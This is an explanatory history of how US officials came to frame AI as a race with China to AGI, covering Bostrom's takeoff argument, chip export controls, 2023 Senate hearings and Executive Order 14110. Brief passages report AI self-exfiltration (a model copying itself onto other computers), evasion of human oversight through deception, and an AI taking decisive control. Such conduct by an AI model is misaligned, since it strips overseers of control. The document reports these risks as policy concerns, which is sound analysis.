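# How the United States government came to describe AI as a race to AGI, 2023 to 2026

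## What race framing is, and what Washington believed by 2022

In the early 2020s, American officials discussing artificial intelligence (AI) talked mostly about leadership. They said the United States was ahead and that policy should keep it there. By 2025 the White House was describing a race that the country had to win, and some people in and around government had identified the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a capable person. The change appears in executive orders, a 2024 National Security Memorandum, a 2025 AI Action Plan, many congressional hearings and a September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence".

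Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side can win and the other lose. This is narrower than rivalry, which doesn't need an end point. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that countries compete over economic output, but there is no "GDP race" because no level of output ends the contest.

Someone who accepts the race framing also has reason to avoid any rule that slows American developers, and to slow Chinese ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this reasoning, set it out as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever its rival does, a country scores higher by racing (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had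 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is much more dangerous than these scores reflect, and that a country can influence whether its rival races.

### The terms

People define AGI differently, so two officials who both expect it by 2030 may expect different systems. Here it means AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) defined it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a much stricter definition, which requires a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

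Superintelligence is further off and means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains, a definition he conceded was vague, as Wilks (2019) noted. "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalized words, is a different term, which the federal government has used since September 2026 for all AI, regardless of capability.

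Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers need compute, meaning chips and data centers, to train and run these models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes that dependence as increasing. This makes export controls important, because these US rules restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, above all to China.

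Much of the argument about AGI developed in what is now called the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. One catastrophe they worry about is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse.

### How a small lead could become a dominant one

The finish line in the AGI version of the race is a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom (2014) defined this in *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough for a single AI project to achieve "complete world domination". More loosely, it means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently. Most inventions spread to competitors within a few years, so the expectation that AI would produce such a lead needs explaining.

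Bostrom's answer starts from a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the intelligence of a system, O is the effort going into improving it (Bostrom's term is "optimization power"), and R is "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project that owns the system, from the rest of the world, and from the system itself. At first people supply nearly all of it. As the system gets better at AI research, its share grows until it outweighs everything people add, a point called the "crossover". From there each improvement increases the effort behind the next one. If R stays constant at some value k, and the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, which gives exponential growth. If improvement also gets easier as the system gets smarter, growth is faster still. In Bostrom's illustration, a system that had been doubling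 in capability every 18 months takes only 7.5 months to double after crossover, and is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months.

Suppose two projects follow this path, one six months ahead of the other, and the climb from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own climb and still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and with it the chance to disable the competition for good. On these numbers, any lead longer than three months would leave the follower short of the crossover when the leader finishes.

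Leads of that size are common. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the great powers competed over in the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and put the gaps between the first country and the second at about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. So one project will almost certainly finish alone if the climb takes days or weeks, but several will probably finish at about the same time if it takes decades.

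The argument therefore depends on the speed of that last stretch, which critics questioned early on. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a mostly admiring review, collected several of their doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found little evidence that more effort greatly speeds up a technology's progress. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio thought growing complexity might stall research. Paul Christiano, commenting under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such fast change,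 Christiano saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional".

Bostrom's argument was mainly about projects and only secondarily about states. He expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, and observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects. The winner could be a country, a company or the AI itself. As Brundage recounts, Bostrom argued that building superintelligence would probably be catastrophic by default, and that people should build it only for the benefit of all humanity. In the book, Bostrom argues both that the winner takes everything and that the winner may lose control of the AI, but a later reader could accept the first argument and ignore the second.

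### Five claims

When an official or a commission talks about AI and China, any of five claims may be in play:

1. American leadership in AI matters.
2. The United States is in a race with China.
3. AGI is the object of the race, and it is near.
4. Whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive advantage.
5. Such systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

None of the later claims follows from those above it, though they are easy to confuse because some people hold all five. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. A person who thinks of AI that way can want the United States to lead, and can worry a great deal about China, without believing in a finish line. Conversely, Dung and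 Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for part of their argument that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive advantage and that other powers are racing for it, but still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest.

Two phrases show how the sorting works. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, quotes the opening line of the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the administration placed the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That phrase makes claims about leadership and a race, but it doesn't mention AGI. It also doesn't include the claim about decisive advantage, which is that a particular machine would give dominance to whoever built it first. A government could pursue the dominance described in the plan by selling more chips and software than anyone else. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review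 Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This phrase makes acquiring AGI the finish line, but it doesn't specify how near AGI is or what the winner gets, or mention loss of control.

It is harder to establish whether anyone in government believed these words than to sort them, and there are three kinds of evidence. The most plentiful is what officials wrote and said in public. It is also the weakest, because people who do not believe in a race can still benefit from talking about one. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Policy is better evidence, provided that it would make sense only if the claim were true. A crash program to build AGI would meet that standard, but a larger research budget would not, because people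 with no view on AGI also support research budgets. The third kind is officials' own accounts, in interviews and memoirs, of what they were thinking. These address the question most directly, but people give them afterwards and tend to remember having foreseen what happened.

### China's 2017 plan and the American reaction

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal for 2030. English-language accounts of that goal differ. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes it as becoming "the global leader" in AI, while Transformer's history has "a world leader". Which version an American official had in mind matters, because a race has only one winner.

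According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from this plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* about a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Vladimir Putin had already said that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". The US government moved more slowly. In April 2018, Defense One noted that the United States still had no AI strategy of its own. The White House launched its American AI Initiative in 2019, the Pentagon released a strategy the same year, and in 2021 a national commission on AI warned that China's progress "should concern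 all Americans".

AGI hardly figures in this, with one exception. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". So the idea of a race to AGI had reached at least a few officials five years before ChatGPT. Most AI researchers would have thought such a project premature. In the surveys that Everitt and colleagues reviewed in 2018, the median expert estimate for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2061, and the review found little consensus on whether or when it would come.

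Some researchers already thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated race rhetoric and an actual race as separate hazards. Either could push developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced its ambitions, but they wanted researchers to look for other ways to describe AI development. The paper shared the best paper award at its conference, but seems to have had little effect on the use of race rhetoric. In April 2023, Holland Michel (2023), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, listed the belief that AI development is "a race" among states as one of four core assumptions of AI policy.

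### Sullivan's speech and the chip controls

The clearest statement of what the Biden administration wanted before ChatGPT is a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, on September 16, 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had used export controls to keep a "relative" advantage, on a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough, and that for certain foundational technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

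Sullivan's examples were "advanced logic and memory chips", though people often quote the passage as a statement about AI. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, in a list of computing technologies that included microelectronics and quantum information systems, and in a passage about giving American researchers access to computing power. He did not use the word "race" or mention AGI. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to compare spending, saying that the $52 billion Congress had just approved for the chip industry was more than the project had cost in real terms.

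Still, the change was large. Under the sliding scale, China could advance as long as the United States advanced too. If the aim is the largest possible lead, every Chinese advance counts as a loss, and no lead is big enough. This is close to race framing, except that it has no finish line.

Three weeks later the policy arrived. Covington (2022), in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a law firm's note, described it as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan's remarks had previewed. On October 7 the Commerce Department's export control office announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a set of restrictions that covered several stages of the supply chain:

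- Exporters now needed a license to send China certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, and in most cases the Bureau would presume that the answer was no.
- The same went for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, including some goods that other countries made with American technology.
- Equipment sales needed a license if the Chinese factory made logic chips of an advanced design at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, and multinationals a case-by-case review.
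- Americans could no longer help such factories develop or produce chips without a license.

Officials justified the export controls mainly on military grounds, and secondarily on human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military planning, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as electronic warfare, and to monitor its own citizens. It also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell where chips would end up. The rule mentioned AI as one of the things that the chips make possible, and cited China's announced intention to become "the world leader in AI by 2030". In a press release issued the same day, an assistant secretary said "a world leader". Officials did not cite AGI or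 loss of control as reasons for the controls.

Jin and colleagues, writing in 2026, call the October controls a decisive shift because they aimed directly at the compute underlying frontier AI. That seems right as a description of the effect, but it is less certain that anyone was thinking about AGI at the time. According to Transformer, the wish to contain China came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Drawing on reporting by WIRED, the article traces the key work on the controls to a handful of people, one of whom had researched existential risk at Oxford. But it contains no statement from any official giving AGI as a reason in 2022, and by its own chronology, the ideas of imminent AGI, a sudden takeoff and decisive strategic advantage caught on in Washington policy circles only after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls.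 It is also unreliable on one detail, since it counts model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) among the things restricted in 2022, and Commerce's list of measures doesn't include them. The case for AGI as a motive in October 2022 therefore rests largely on who some of the people were. The controls themselves don't show the motive, because an official who cared only about missile simulations and one who expected AGI within the decade would both have wanted them.

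## 2023: extinction warnings and the China argument reach Congress and the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the summer of 2023 senators were asking AI developers whether such systems could cause human extinction. Two arguments reached Washington in those months. One was that advanced AI might escape human control or help someone commit mass murder, so the government should regulate it. The other was that China was also working on AI, so the government should be careful about slowing American companies down. The two arguments are in tension, but some people made both.

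### The extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed it. The letter drew a lot of attention, but the laboratories did not pause.

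On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Representative Ted Lieu and Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also signed.

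The statement contains only the last of the five claims, the one about catastrophe. It doesn't mention AGI, a date or any country. It also contains no specific policy proposal, which is probably why people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. It is good evidence that the people running the leading laboratories were willing to sign a warning about extinction, but little evidence of what they wanted governments to do.

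Critics explain the signatures less charitably. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that warnings of extinction make the companies that issue them look indispensable and draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as the algorithmic monitoring of warehouse workers. The first of the 2023 hearings in Congress was not mostly about future catastrophe, which suggests that the warnings had not diverted Congress's attention in this way.

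### Two hearings in the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held both of the hearings most relevant here. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records the May 16 testimony of Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI. A second transcript with the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records the July 25 testimony of Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The table shows what each witness said aloud.

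| Witness | AGI or superhuman AI | China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (May) | Gave AGI as the reason to license developers; unsure when it would come | Warned that a badly designed agency could let China move faster | A licensing agency, safety tests, independent audits, international standards |
| Marcus (May) | "Not that close"; perhaps 50 years | Did not name it; said research must keep pace with foreign rivals | Safety review before mass release, an agency with recall powers, money for safety research |
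| Montgomery (May) | Did not raise it | Did not raise it | Rules for high-risk uses, disclosure, impact assessments |
| Amodei (July) | Did not use the term; warned of "truly autonomous" models | Spoke of adversaries, without naming China | A secure chip supply chain, mandatory testing, money for the science of testing |
| Bengio (July) | Human-level AI possible within a few years or a few decades | Wanted an agreement with it on safety | Licensing, as much money for safety as for capability, research with allies |
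| Russell (July) | Called AGI the field's stated goal, which many researchers saw on the horizon | Thought its threat "slightly overstated" | An agency, a kill switch, recall of systems that break the rules |

At the May hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. When pressed again, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction. The extinction statement, which Altman signed, came out two weeks later.

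Most of the hearing was about election misinformation, copyright in country music, local newspapers, privacy, and the mistakes Congress felt it had made with social media. Near the end, Altman said approvingly that they had spent most of the time on current risks. This is evidence against O'Sullivan's account, at least for May. AGI came up when Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what a licensing scheme could look like. Altman replied that current models did not need one, but that as developers headed towards AGI, the government should treat it as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Hirono agreed and asked Marcus what sort of scheme could deal with AGI.

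Altman told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest rule would be to license any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He preferred a rule based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder to write. He also proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The rules would mostly exempt smaller companies and open-source developers.

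China came up repeatedly in May, but people drew different conclusions. Lindsey Graham said no international body would work unless it did something about "the China part", an argument for wider regulation. Chris Coons worried because Beijing wanted Chinese AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values. Only Altman and Blumenthal used China as a reason not to slow down, Altman when Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency and Blumenthal when rejecting the six-month pause. "We have adversaries that are moving ahead", Blumenthal said, though he also endorsed safeguards. He mentioned classified briefings on threats from China and other countries but postponed discussing them.

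The mood had changed by July 25, when Blumenthal opened a Senate Judiciary hearing by talking about machines out of control, engineered pandemics and human extinction. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the senators for taking existential risk seriously. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (a movement whose donors fund AI safety research), said the senators spent a surprising amount of time on it.

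Blumenthal also went further than the witnesses, dropping most of their uncertainty about how soon AGI would arrive. He told them that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for when AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. He said truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not a lot longer. Bengio's estimate ranged from a few years to a couple of decades.

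### How the two arguments met

Amodei joined the two arguments more clearly than anyone else in either hearing. Altman had presented regulation and the American lead as a trade-off, since a clumsy agency could make the country lose its lead. Amodei asked for both. His first request was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the trained models on company servers, both to keep its lead and to keep the technology from "bad actors". His second was that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Securing the supply chain would make such testing feasible by giving the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies without giving up its lead.

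Amodei's argument therefore offered people mainly concerned about catastrophe a reason to support the October 2022 chip controls, and people mainly concerned about China a reason to accept safety rules. It assumes some kind of race, because breathing room is only useful if a competitor is behind. But Amodei did not say that the United States had to build AGI first, or that whoever did would dominate the rest.

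Hawley asked whether Congress should restrict components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that and was more worried about where American products ended up. Hawley then asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, where a very large share of the chips are at least partly made. Russell answered that if it happened tomorrow "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Hawley concluded that the United States should decouple from China wherever it could in the supply chain. This was a familiar position on trade, and Hawley did not connect it to AGI.

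The other two witnesses offered little support for a race. Blumenthal asked whether China was America's closest competitor. Russell, who a month earlier had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI, thought Britain probably was. He said the Chinese had mostly built copies that were "not nearly as good" as the systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He considered them strong in areas like face recognition, and estimated that about 40 of 50 leading startups at an event in Tianjin had state security as their main customer. But he also said that China had declared its intention to lead the world, and was probably spending more public money than the United States, though less private money.

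Bengio wanted to work with allies on defences against rogue AI, starting perhaps with the G7, and to agree on safety measures with China "as the first interlocutor". He did not want any single country to win, because a democracy that controlled a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, and nobody could check it if it were the only country doing the work. He took the power of such systems as seriously as Bostrom did, and concluded that a group of countries should do the work together.

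No one in either transcript said that the United States must reach AGI before China. Speakers used the word "race" in other ways. Blumenthal feared a race to the bottom, Amodei wanted a race to the top on safety, and Bengio hoped that multilateral oversight would "mitigate an AI arms race". Russell came closest to connecting China with AGI, but he said that the Chinese were behind.

### A study of the hearings

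The subcommittee held four more hearings on AI by the end of 2024, on legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of testimony by theme, looking for assumptions about AI that many speakers shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that carries the country's values and serves its interests. Leach calls the third assumption "AI nationalism".

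The best examples come from industry. At the third hearing, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, asked senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". At the fifth, Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, urged Congress not to copy China's state-driven model of regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. Leach argues that senators took up this way of talking, and cites Coons on Chinese values. On this account, appeals to the nation mainly made regulation look un-American.

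That is plausible for Dally and Gupta but doesn't fit some of the other evidence. Leach quotes Amy Klobuchar on an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of nationalism that favours industry, but in the July transcript she is calling for guardrails and complaining that Congress has left other countries to write the rules. Leach treats Altman's wish to protect small companies as an argument for unfettered development, but Altman's next sentences in the May transcript propose licensing the largest systems "in a very intense way". The study gives no counts, so it can't show how common each theme was or whether nationalism grew over the two years. Leach also chose the theoretical approach, which looks for hidden industry power, before reading the testimony.

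Nearly all the examples are about leadership, values and markets, so they mostly fit the first of the five claims, with a little of the second. None of the passages that Leach collects under nationalism mentions AGI, although people at the same hearings, sometimes the same speakers, did bring it up.

### Andreessen's race

The strongest statement of race framing in these months came from outside the Senate, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an opponent of the safety argument. On June 6, a week after the extinction statement, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it he wrote, as quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the United States and the West do not.

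Andreessen reached this conclusion after dismissing the other risks. He wrote that AI was a machine, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He compared the people calling for regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers of the Prohibition era, saying that some were sincere and others hoped the law would shut out their competitors. He therefore argued that American companies should build AI as fast as they could. He proposed applying Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose," to China.

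This fully frames AI as a race, but the prize is different from Bostrom's. Andreessen feared that China would use AI to control its population, then spread that system of control abroad through its telecoms networks, loans and apps. A country wins this race by getting its technology used around the world, without having to build or control a superintelligence. Andreessen accepted the second claim and firmly rejected the fifth, and his argument didn't depend on the third or fourth.

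Andreessen's essay shows that someone could arrive at a complete version of the race framing in mid-2023 without borrowing from the AI safety community. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies that regulation might burden, so he may not have been sincere, but the essay would show this either way.

### Forums behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so he set up a series of private "AI Insight Forums". The first met on September 13, 2023, the day after the subcommittee's third hearing (Miller 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended, along with labour and civil rights leaders. Nine forums had met by early December. On the last day, senators held one session on long-term risks, including what the organizers called doomsday scenarios, and another on national security.

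These meetings were closed to the public, so it is harder to say who argued what than it is for the hearings, although many participants released written statements. The four senators who ran the meetings published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was and asked committees to define it and assess how likely and how dangerous it might be, but they did not adopt AGI as a national goal.

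### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Much of it dealt with civil rights, workers, consumers and the government's own use of AI. O'Sullivan points out that its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models.

Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps, had to tell the government about it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was roughly five times higher and was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, Biden set it a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. About the models themselves, they had to disclose:

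- their training plans, and how they protected the training from interference;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model behave dangerously.

The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and collect information from it. A licensing system like the one Altman had asked for would almost certainly have needed a new law. The order set no safety limits for models, and a company whose model did badly in testing had to report the results but could still release it. O'Sullivan therefore overstates the requirement when he writes that firms had to show that their models stayed within specified safety limits. The compute threshold resembles the "easiest" rule that Altman had described in May,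 but the idea was already circulating widely, so the resemblance doesn't show that the White House got it from him.

The order makes only some of the five claims. Biden said plainly that the United States should lead in AI, but the order doesn't name China, describe a race, or mention AGI or a decisive advantage. When it discusses foreign threats, it refers to adversaries and malicious cyber actors. One provision directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking, which would have covered Chinese customers among others.

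The fifth claim appears in the order's definitions. The reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples of such a threat: making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight through deception. The third example made loss of control part of a legal definition in a presidential order, five months after the extinction statement. The order required little more than information about this risk, but the officials who included it presumably thought it was at least possible.

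The administration was handling its rivalry with China separately, and had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. Biden also left most military and intelligence uses of AI out of the order's main provisions. He gave his national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on AI, covering how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should use it and how to respond when adversaries used it against the United States. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024.

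## The commissions, think tanks and funders that brought AGI to officials

Several of the officials behind the Biden administration's AI measures came from a small group of Washington institutions that had been studying AI and China since about 2018. These institutions shared funders, and people moved between them. Their ideas reached government through commissioned reports, private briefings, staff who took government jobs, fellows whose salaries a nonprofit paid, and draft text that officials could paste into a bill or an order. At first these ideas had little to do with AGI.

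### The commission of 2021 and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defense bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. The other 13 commissioners included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's chief scientist, and Jason Matheny, who had recently founded a think tank at Georgetown University. Taxpayers funded the commission. Federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff, according to its *Letter from the Executive Director*.

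The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The commission wanted the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, to work with allies on restricting sales of chipmaking equipment, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The last goal is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan abandoned in September 2022, so the White House went further on this point than the commission had asked.

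The commissioners described a race with no finish line. They said that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon", and borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". They thought that progress in AI built on itself and gave "significant first-mover advantages", a much weaker claim than saying that one machine would let its owner dominate everyone else. They barely mentioned AGI. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, has a short item on "more general" AI in its overview of the technology. The item describes existing systems as narrow and fundamentally different from people. The executive summary focuses on the dangers of cyberattacks, disinformation and accidental escalation between armed forces. The commissioners also recommended that the United States affirm that only humans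 can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also made its advice easy to adopt by supplying draft legislation and draft executive orders along with its recommendations. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, wrote in Defense One that the plan should resonate with many people in the White House and Congress. Transformer's history of the race idea credits the commission with a lasting influence on policy and on who carried it out.

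The law required the commission to disband, but its staff wanted to continue. AI Today (2025) recounts that Henry Kissinger suggested modeling the new effort on the Special Studies Project, which he had run for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s. It became the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt chaired and funded through his family's philanthropy. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, ran it. Many of the same people had worked on the commission's 2021 report, which gave general AI a single item in 16 chapters. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, SCSP wrote a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* on how to win an "AGI competition with China".

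### Open Philanthropy and the Georgetown think tank

Schmidt's money went mostly to work on American competitiveness, while Open Philanthropy, the other large private funder, was mainly concerned about catastrophe. Its money comes primarily from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has close ties to effective altruism. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that by October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2025, its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic, and the foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

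Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of Transformer, whose article on these institutions this history draws on, and it funds the journalism center where the article's author is a resident. Transformer discloses both facts in the article, and it still lists the foundation's grantees among the groups that "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking about a race. But the connection is a reason to check the article against other sources where possible.

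The foundation's first big investment in Washington policy research was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown in 2019 with a $55 million grant. CSET published far more about chips, data and skilled workers than about AGI. Its researchers mapped the supply chain for advanced chips and identified the machines China could not make itself, which was useful to anyone designing export controls. Its staff did not all believe that China was about to win. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, argued in a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones, and that regulating American companies would not give China the lead.

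CSET probably had more influence through its staff. Three of them took White House posts in 2021:

| Person | Before | In the White House | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; head of the intelligence agencies' research arm; founding director of CSET; member of the 2021 commission | Senior posts on technology and national security, March 2021 to mid-2022 | President of RAND from July 2022 |
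| Tarun Chhabra | Specialist in China and foreign policy at the Brookings Institution and CSET | Senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff from January 2021, later its technology coordinator, until January 2025 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic from 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | Scholar of cybersecurity and AI at CSET | Technology posts from 2021, then special adviser on AI, until January 2025 | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |

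Transformer, following WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls to this group, but the dates and the members' careers make it less clear that people worried about extinction drove the policy. Matheny had the clearest background in existential risk of the three. He may well have worked on the controls, but he left for RAND three months before they came out. Chhabra, who was still there, was known for his work on China and could have drawn on CSET's research to design the controls.

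### RAND and CNAS

RAND is a research organization that began by advising the Air Force after the Second World War and still gets most of its money from the US government. Under Matheny it took on much more work on advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy became an important donor. Politico reported in December 2023 that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND says in a note to later testimony by its vice president Jim Mitre that it discloses who pays for its published research and protects its researchers' independence.

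There is direct evidence that RAND influenced Biden's policy. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The executive action was almost certainly Executive Order 14110. "Informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to sending a memo, and leaders tend to tell their staff that the work matters. Still, his remark is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a proposal and a policy. It connects RAND with rules on chips and safety reporting, but the order did not mention China or a race.

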